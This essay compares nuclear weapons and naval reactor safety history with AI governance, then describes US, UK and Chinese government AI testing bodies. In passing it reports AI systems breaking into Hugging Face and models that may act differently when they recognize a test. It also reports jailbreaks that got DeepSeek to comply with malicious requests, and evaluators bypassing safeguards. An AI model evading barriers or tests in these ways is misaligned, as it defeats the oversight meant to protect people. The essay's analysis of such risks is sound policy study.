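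The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried, caused the most concern. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The air force kept the SRAM-A on alert for another decade. In May 1990 Energy Department officials assured a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim in their testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The defence secretary took the missile off alert the next month.

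At the beginning of 1990, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), and only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Conventional high explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, compared with at least 1,200 for the insensitive kind.

The military waited partly because modifications competed with new weapons for money and officials expected to retire many of the old weapons soon. Insensitive explosive is also safer but has only about two-thirds the energy of conventional explosive, pound for pound. For the navy's Trident II missile, using it would have meant accepting somewhat smaller explosions, about 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A shorter range would have left the submarines less ocean to hide in. In 1983 the navy chose conventional explosive, and officials judged the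 extra danger very small because submarines and their bases are isolated.

These reasons had some merit, especially while war with the Soviet Union seemed possible. But they don't explain why the air force kept the SRAM-A on alert for so long, and the Drell panel found no technical reason to delay fitting ENDS to every weapon. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which in practice let the armed services decide how much safety their operations allowed. The service that used a weapon chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that service. An officer who pressed a safety complaint could damage his career.

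Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* was more favourable, because no American weapon had ever accidentally produced a nuclear yield. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, most of the panel's concerns had gone away by 1995, largely because the government had retired the older weapons. The end of the Cold War probably did more to bring the stockpile up to the Walske criteria than two decades of having those standards in place.

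### Good organization or good luck?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to test two theories about dangerous technology. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures combine in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that each failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Researchers at Berkeley who studied operations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers argued instead that "high-reliability organizations" can run hazardous technology with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people constantly and learn from mistakes.

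Sagan considered nuclear weapons a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or war. He searched for near misses and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

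Backups could also create dangers. At the time of the Thule crash, the air force kept a B-52 near the base to confirm that the base's missile-warning radar had not been destroyed. If the bomber had crashed into the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the bomber and the base, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He found that the organizations learned poorly from near misses, partly because people had reasons to hide their mistakes, and secrecy made hiding them easier. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that his group had described how some unusual organizations worked and had never promised that others could avoid accidents by copying them.

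The near misses fit either theory, since someone stopped the fighters in Wisconsin. Sagan's point about learning is much harder to rebut, because from 1973 to 1984 the government knew how to make its older weapons safer and did not modify them.

### Rickover's system

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactor programme from 1949 to 1982. He described his methods to Congress two months after the Three Mile Island accident, in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979).

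Hyman Rickover held posts in the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (later the Department of Energy) at the same time, so one person was responsible for reactor design, construction, training, operation and repair. He thought that when several officials share responsibility, nobody is responsible. About a quarter of the engineers at his headquarters had been in the programme for more than twenty years. Stevens notes that military officers in the weapons programme, by contrast, tended to stay only briefly.

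Rickover also had the power to stop work. Several times he had equipment redesigned or rebuilt despite the cost and delay. He refused when others pressed him to make submarines lighter by cutting their radiation shielding, because he had calculated that removing 100 tons would reduce a typical submarine's weight by 2% and expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

Rickover's engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances rather than average ones. They used ordinary water as the coolant because they understood it well, and they built reactors that could handle expected changes in power without immediate action by the operator. They tested designs on full prototypes on land. He personally interviewed every officer who applied, and operators trained for a year, half of it on a working prototype, before joining their first nuclear ship. They kept training aboard and faced regular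 inspections.

By May 1979 the programme had 153 reactors, most of them in its 127 nuclear ships, and more than 1,800 reactor-years of experience. Rickover said that it had never had a reactor accident and that since 1967 nobody in it had exceeded its annual radiation limit of five rem.

These were his own claims, and an accident-free record of that length could not prove an extremely low risk. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Here that limit is 3/1,800, or one accident in 600 reactor-years. The record was therefore consistent with a fleet of 153 reactors having an accident as often as every four years. The navy has reported no reactor accidents in the decades since, which makes the case for a low risk much stronger.

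Other military reactor programmes had worse safety records. In January 1961, an operator at a US Army reactor in Idaho pulled a control rod out too far by hand, and the resulting explosion killed all three men there. That July, the reactor of the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks. In 1985, another Soviet submarine reactor exploded during refuelling and killed ten people.

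### Two lost submarines

The United States has lost two nuclear submarines at sea. The *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the water had caused electrical failures, which shut down the reactor. The submarine could no longer drive itself upwards, and it also failed to blow the water out of its ballast tanks, probably because ice blocked the air lines. The *Scorpion* sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The navy never established the cause, though investigators have suggested an accident with a torpedo or a battery.

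Neither the sinking of the *Thresher* nor that of the *Scorpion* is known to have begun with a reactor accident. But the shutdown of the *Thresher*'s reactor probably contributed to its loss, and Rickover's programme later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster. After the *Thresher* sank, the navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that requires inspection and written proof for every part that keeps water out or helps a submarine surface. The navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE; the *Scorpion* had not yet received the full set of changes when it sank.

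### Why the reactors did better

| | Nuclear weapons | Naval reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the threshold? | A Pentagon committee | Rickover's office, within federal radiation limits |
| What did the testers test? | Parts and computer models | Full prototypes and reactors in daily use |
| Who checked the tester? | Groups led by the service that used the weapon | Two outside nuclear safety bodies, without a veto |
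| What followed from failure? | Often nothing for years | Rickover could stop work or remove operators |
| Who could see the result? | Mostly people with clearances | The public could read annual radiation reports, but not the designs |

Both programmes largely judged their own safety, a practice that had caused so much harm at the AEC's plants. Rickover submitted his work for review to the independent NRC and its advisory committee, but the NRC did not license his reactors. Something other than independent regulation must therefore explain why the two programmes had a better safety record than the plants.

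One difference is that an unsafe reactor put the navy at immediate risk. The crew lived beside it and depended on it to get home, and a serious accident in a foreign port might have ended the whole programme. A dangerous bomb looked like a safe one until a crash or a fire, and making it safer could reduce its military value. But Soviet crews also lived beside their reactors, and their safety record was worse, so shared danger cannot be the whole explanation. Rickover had the authority to refuse a ship or a schedule he thought unsafe, and the technical knowledge to judge when he should. Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, also attributes the navy's safety record largely to an office that combined technical competence with authority.

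Rickover's authority came from outside the navy. He told Congress that it had consistently supported him for thirty years, while the navy and the Pentagon had not. The arrangement was risky because it depended on one man's judgement and honesty. In 1985 the navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built many of his submarines. After he left, the government kept the joint post and gave his successors eight-year terms.

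To achieve a similar record, an AI programme would need an office with its own experts, a leader who stayed long enough to be answerable for the results, and the power to stop a training run or a release. It would have to test whole systems in realistic conditions before using them, and have outsiders review the results. The weapons programme suggests that standards also need a deadline for systems already in service to comply, and that someone who does not benefit from a system's performance must be able to withdraw it. Even then, probably nobody could assign odds like Walske's to an AI failure.

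Rickover warned against adopting only the easy parts of his system. An admiral whose ships kept breaking down once asked him for a copy of one procedure, but the procedure did not help. The American arrangements for AI in 2026 have only some of the parts of Rickover's system, and no official has authority over the whole process.

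## Where the nuclear precedents fit AI and where they fail

A lesson from nuclear history applies to AI only if the reason behind it still holds. Outside review helped at the AEC because officials tend to excuse their own programmes, and they would probably do the same with any technology. Walske's limit of one in a million depended on what engineers knew about fires, lightning and switches, and nobody knows as much about how AI systems fail. Scholars have argued for about a decade over how much of this history applies to AI.

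### Forty-three attempts to learn from nuclear history

To review this literature, Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". She kept a work if it was mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She left out works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only wanted to extend existing treaties to particular military uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas:

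- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He warns against putting off AI safety research in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.
- **International security and strategy.** One model of a technology race found that investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
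- **International institutions.** Many authors discuss an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, but most of them stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer and more optimistic group borrows from nuclear power and aviation. One proposal would make developers show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance.

Hatz thinks the analogy is useful even though the technologies differ greatly. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, examples of failed policies to avoid, and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, researchers can still learn from finding out why.

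This is a fair defence, but her selection of works favours it. She left out works without recommendations, so she mostly kept authors who thought they had found something to learn. The review shows how people use the analogy but cannot show how often it misleads them.

### Owners and customers

The Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissionable material, and the government could order a change to any weapon. Today's frontier models belong to private companies, which also employ most of the people who understand them. A security agency therefore needs a law, a contract or a threat to enforce a safety standard. It also cannot easily copy Admiral Rickover, who controlled the design of the Navy's reactors and had his own experts.

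Private ownership also has an advantage, because a government that does not build the models has less reason to excuse their faults, unless it is also a customer that wants to use them for hacking.

Nuclear technology never had a market like AI's. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the main customer for bombs was the state. When the air force took the SRAM-A missile off alert, no business had to stop work. Withdrawing a popular AI model would disrupt many customers and cost its developer revenue, so a regulator would face strong pressure to leave it in service.

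AI's mix of civilian and military uses also makes it hard to write rules for military AI alone. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That might help arms control but would do less for safety, because a civilian agent can also cause serious harm.

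Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, doubts that the line between peaceful and military nuclear use was ever that clear. She points out that most proliferation crises involved disagreement about where it lay. Still, nuclear negotiators could argue about measurable things, such as how far a country had enriched its uranium.

### Chips as the new uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) develops the comparison in detail, likening chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium and data centres to enrichment plants. Enriching uranium and training advanced AI models are both slow and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them.

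Nuclear inspectors use enrichment capacity to estimate a country's breakout time, the minimum time it would need to make enough material for one weapon. A similar estimate is possible for AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose an undeclared data centre has 10,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would reach the threshold in

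10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. By comparison, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

But chips, unlike uranium, do not emit radiation that border guards might detect, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. The concentration of chip production also may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites conflicting assessments of China's chip industry, from "generations behind" in important equipment to close to parity with recent Western designs.

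Control of chips is useful for safety standards mainly as leverage. A government could allow only developers that met a standard to buy or rent large numbers of chips. Counting chips would show who could train a powerful model, but not whether the model was safe.

### Copying, and the lag of open models

Knowing how to design a nuclear bomb has rarely been enough to build one, because a country still needs the fissile material. Stolen model weights are much more useful than a stolen bomb design. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a thief with the weights can skip the most expensive step. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights.

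A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw or correct it. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them or make other people install a fix. Safety testing therefore has to happen before the weights are released, and theft of the weights has much the same effect as releasing the model untested.

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. These open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, but probably only by a short time. One assessment that Ansari cites found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, became competitive within months of leading American releases.

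The lag between closed and open models limits what a standard for closed models can achieve. If open models are eight months behind and a government blocks a dangerous closed model for a year, the public can get a similar capability from an open model for the last four months, possibly with weaker safeguards. The delay could still be worthwhile if software companies and hospitals used the first eight months to improve their defences.

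### What an inspector can check

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity meters and visits to data centres. In one study, software also recognized AI training from a computer cluster's activity with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested this method against customers who try to disguise their work.

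The tools a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed. They include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. By one estimate, on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

A determined state could probably defeat the protection on any chip it holds, but secretly doing so to thousands would be very difficult. Ansari therefore recommends the IAEA's approach, in which seals and records are meant to reveal tampering and need not prevent it.

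War on the Rocks describes how such a treaty might work. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The plan assumes that both sides already want restraint. NIPP, a defence think tank, considers it a category error to apply the counts and caps of arms control to a general-purpose technology.

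Inside one country, inspection is much easier because a law can give officials access to the model itself. They would then have to judge its behaviour, and nuclear inspectors have little experience that would help with that. Governments mostly don't do even the simpler task of checking how much computing power a developer has used. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

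### Odds of failure, and systems that act

Engineers designed strong links for nuclear weapons to guard against known hazards, such as stray current and extreme heat. AI developers have no comparable list of what might make an agent exceed its instructions.

A developer can run the same model millions of times, which is an advantage over Sandia, which could never have made enough switches for such a test. By the rule of thumb that applied to Rickover's reactors, three million trials without a failure would suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but only if the trials resemble real use. Customers make requests that nobody anticipated, attackers search for the worst ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Even at a rate of one in a million, a model that carried out 100 million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day.

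Nuclear weapons also do not look for ways around their own locks. OpenAI's systems did something close to that when they broke into Hugging Face. This weakens the arithmetic behind the strong links, which reached one in a million by multiplying two independent chances of one in a thousand. Suppose that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the first of two barriers, and that the skill that defeats it also defeats the second half the time. The agent's chance of passing both is

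1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000,

which is 500 times higher than one in a million. As at Goldsboro, a single cause would get past several safety devices, except that here the cause is the ability of the system itself.

The wartime calculation about igniting the atmosphere is a better precedent, because it relied on pessimistic assumptions and a wide margin instead of a probability. AI testers can do something similar by training and prompting a model as hard as they can to perform a dangerous task. If the model still fails badly, the developer has a reasonable safety argument. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable. At some point testers will no longer be able to say that a model lacks the skill, and they will need evidence about how it behaves.

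### A threshold that will not stay still

The amount of plutonium needed for a chain reaction has not changed since 1945, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today and the requirement halves every year. After two years the requirement reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and after that a developer could create the capability without crossing it.

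A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. The computing power used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, or about 16-fold in two years. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced models would then cover many that were well behind.

Developers can also avoid such a threshold deliberately. A company could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stayed below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train that model. A company could also split one training run among several cloud providers. According to a RAND analysis, a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

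AI standards therefore need regular revision and should depend on what a model can do as well as on the size of its training run. Any security agency that sets them will have a lot of discretion, because it will have to repeatedly change the threshold at which they apply.

### The case against the analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the opposing case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input, because chips can be smuggled, other countries can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

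Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI's strategic value differs from that of nuclear weapons. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, so it makes sense to keep the number of owners as low as possible. AI is more like engines or electricity, whose benefits depend on how good the technology is and how well people use it. Keeping a country one generation behind in AI may slow it down without denying it much of the benefit. They accept that superintelligence might change this but consider the idea unproven.

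The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published an article arguing that the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, since AI development already spans tens of firms and countries. It recommended focusing on norms of responsible behaviour.

These are strong objections to a nuclear-style ban on the spread of AI, although predictions of uncontrollable spread have been wrong before. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them. The objections are much weaker against applying nuclear lessons about safety. Horowitz and Kahn themselves recommend the US Food and Drug Administration as an alternative model, which could be stricter about safety than the nuclear one. The agency makes companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and the United States has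 imposed no such duty on AI developers.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that nuclear institutions can offer lessons for AI even though the technologies differ physically. Röhrlich says that history offers lessons but no blueprints, and that the IAEA's founders were as uncertain about nuclear energy as today's policymakers are about AI. The AEC's withheld letter about the reactor near Detroit shows what an agency may do when a safety warning threatens a project it supports, which has very little to do with the physics of uranium.

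### Aviation and biotechnology

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as precedents for AI, and concluded that the right model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear governance may fit if dangerous AI needs large resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, but genetic engineering is a closer precedent if dangerous AI is widely accessible.

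The best lesson from aviation is how the industry learns from failure. Investigators independent of the airline and manufacturer examine crashes, and pilots report near misses. One of the works in Hatz's review suggests that AI developers should decide in advance which incidents they will report. Aviation also provides another example of the danger of letting companies judge their own safety. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

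Biotechnology scientists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, before anybody had been hurt. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous work. But the rules were compulsory only for institutions with federal research money, so private companies followed them voluntarily. An AI standard that relied on government funding or contracts could similarly fail to bind companies that had neither.

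### When the NSA helped to write public standards

Cryptography is the closest precedent for who should set AI standards, because a security agency, the NSA, helped write rules for commercial software. Its mission to protect American communications conflicted with its mission to break into other people's.

In the 1970s the US standards bureau, now NIST, wanted a public method of encryption for banks and businesses. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA advised on it. According to the NSA's own declassified history, the agency helped strengthen the tables that scramble the data but also pressed for a shorter key, the secret number that unlocks a message. IBM had planned for 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56.

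Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables used in the DES cipher. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new attack on ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's designers had known about the attack in the 1970s but kept quiet at the NSA's request, so critics could not have known how strong the tables were.

The shorter key did harm security, though. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. With a 64-bit key, the same search would have taken 256 (2⁸) times as long, or about 20 months.

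The second case was much worse. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method designed by the NSA for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The method used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict later "random" numbers from a small sample. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, but NIST dropped the method only after newspapers reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, that the NSA had planted the weakness.

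Others can also exploit a weakness of this kind, not just the agency that creates it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that someone had secretly altered its software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced one of the two points with their own, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic.

Export rules caused a similar problem. As *Restricting dangerous research* recounts, American companies had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using this old, weak encryption.

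The NSA was equally expert in both cases, so expertise alone cannot explain why it improved the DES tables and apparently sabotaged Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders could read and test both standards, which eventually protected the public. Even then, experts needed more than a decade to confirm that the tables were sound, and NIST ignored a correct warning for six years. The NSA's current threshold for AI models is classified, so outside experts cannot examine it in the same way.

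### Which lessons survive

| Lesson from nuclear history | Does it hold for AI? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders should check the people who run the tests | Yes | Agencies and companies both have reasons to excuse their own work |
| Someone needs the power to stop unsafe work | Yes | But private ownership means that the power has to come from a law or contract |
| Make pessimistic assumptions where data are missing | Yes | Testers can push a model as hard as possible towards a dangerous task |
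| Control the scarce input | Partly | Chips are scarce for now, but released weights bypass the control |
| Withdraw a system that proves unsafe | Partly | This works on a developer's own servers, but not once the weights are public |
| Set a numerical limit and keep it for decades | No | The computing power behind a given capability keeps falling |
| State the odds of an accident | No | Nobody has a reliable account of how the failures arise |
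| Multiply the reliability of separate barriers | No | A capable agent may defeat several barriers with the same skill |

The nuclear lessons that apply to AI are mostly about organizations, and they would apply to a civilian regulator as much as to the Pentagon. The others depend on physical facts about nuclear weapons that have no equivalent in AI. This somewhat weakens the case for security institutions, since much of their nuclear success came from guarding scarce material and engineering devices whose failures they understood.

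National security institutions keep a clear advantage in protecting chips and weights from theft. That protection matters more for AI than protecting bomb designs did for nuclear weapons, because a stolen model can be used without a uranium plant.

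## Government AI testing bodies in the United States, Britain and China

The United States and Britain each have a small civilian institute that tests frontier models and works closely with security agencies. China relies on a standards committee under its internet regulator, and companies must show they meet its requirements before offering a chatbot to the public. All three governments describe this work as a matter of security, but they look for different dangers and publish very different amounts.

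### From Biden's executive order to CAISI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to describe how they protected the model weights and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws.

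Although the order used a defence law, it covered models that might evade human control through deception, as well as those that might enable powerful cyberattacks or make it much easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It did not require models to achieve any particular test result, so a developer that reported an alarming one had complied. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a detailed rule on regular reporting.

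The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, which tested AI models, inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It continued after Biden's executive order on AI ended, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to study foreign AI. According to the think tank IFP, this shifted its mandate towards national security.

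The Trump administration showed little interest in testing models before release until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House was also considering an executive order on how to evaluate frontier models before release.

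The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week, without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The agreements apparently remained in force. Some federal officials had questioned whether the government should have unreleased models, because foreign spies might try to steal them. Government testing does add to this risk, since every additional place that holds a model has to be protected.

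In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again. Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### What the evaluators receive

CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They do this because a normal model may refuse to write an attack program even if it is able to, which would hide that ability from evaluators. After testing these versions, evaluators can try to bypass the safeguards on the normal version to see how much effort it takes to get the same help.

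By May 2026 CAISI, a small office, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had still not released. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these tests found a serious problem or what the developers did about it.

The best-known published evaluations are of Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Two months later CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This evaluation mostly measured capability rather than safety, in skills including hacking, programming and mathematics. CAISI found the model the most capable in China at the time, though behind the leading American ones.

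CAISI gets expertise it lacks from other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. It set up the taskforce in November 2024, under Biden, and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the Pentagon, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

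The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If a model gave detailed advice on designing a nuclear warhead, computer scientists at CAISI could not tell whether the advice was correct. The people who can judge it work at the weapons laboratories and are not allowed to discuss the answer in public. An ordinary civilian office therefore could not run this test, which is probably the best argument for involving security institutions in AI evaluation, though it applies to only a few subjects.

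Testing agents takes more work than marking answers. Sayash Kapoor, an AI evaluation researcher, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look right even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way, so the tester has to read every step. IFP points out that evaluators may have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem, merely tried every possibility, or was given a faulty question. They also have to experiment with the software around the model, because a poor set-up can make a capable model look weak.

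CAISI also develops new tests with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models often recognized that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

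DualChem is meant to help measure "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives a person. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring it, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift tests measure the danger from people misusing a model, not from an agent's own conduct.

### A small office without a veto

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $26 million to do a minimal version of the tasks the White House had given it, and $84 million to do them in full. IFP wants a larger CAISI, and its estimates depend on its own staffing assumptions, but the White House requested $27 million for 2027.

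The gap with the companies is much larger. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, said CAISI lacked the companies' technical staff and computing power. She thought the new agreements might give it more resources. That would be welcome, but it would make CAISI more dependent on the companies it tests.

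CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's new executive order, which gave the NSA the leading role in testing cyber capabilities. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Wall Street Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Officials were increasingly worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

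Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because other researchers build on its findings. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Both cited rivalry with China as a reason for openness, so treating AI as a security matter does not always lead people to favour secrecy.

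CAISI still publishes some work. In July it and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI also led the work on the October guidance for handling agents that act without instruction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guidance drew on CAISI's own experience of testing models securely. But outsiders have mostly lost access to the centre's independent account of how particular models performed.

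In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury awkward findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for losing an independent tester.

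Even a well-funded CAISI would lack power over the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and that CAISI played only a marginal part in deciding to impose export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. One bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would let CAISI license private auditors, though developers could still ignore the auditors' advice.

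Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. Possible new homes include the Departments of Energy, War and State. The AEC's history shows the risk of having the same agency promote a technology and judge its safety, but the Department of War would have its own conflict of interest because it wants to use the models.

### Britain changes a name and keeps publishing

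Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

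The institute stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, but it has close links with the intelligence services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

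AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. AP puts CAISI's $10 million appropriation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer counts CAISI's full $15 million and says AISI has almost six times as much. These comparisons imply similar British budgets of about $80 million and just under $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, but it has no more legal power than CAISI to stop a release.

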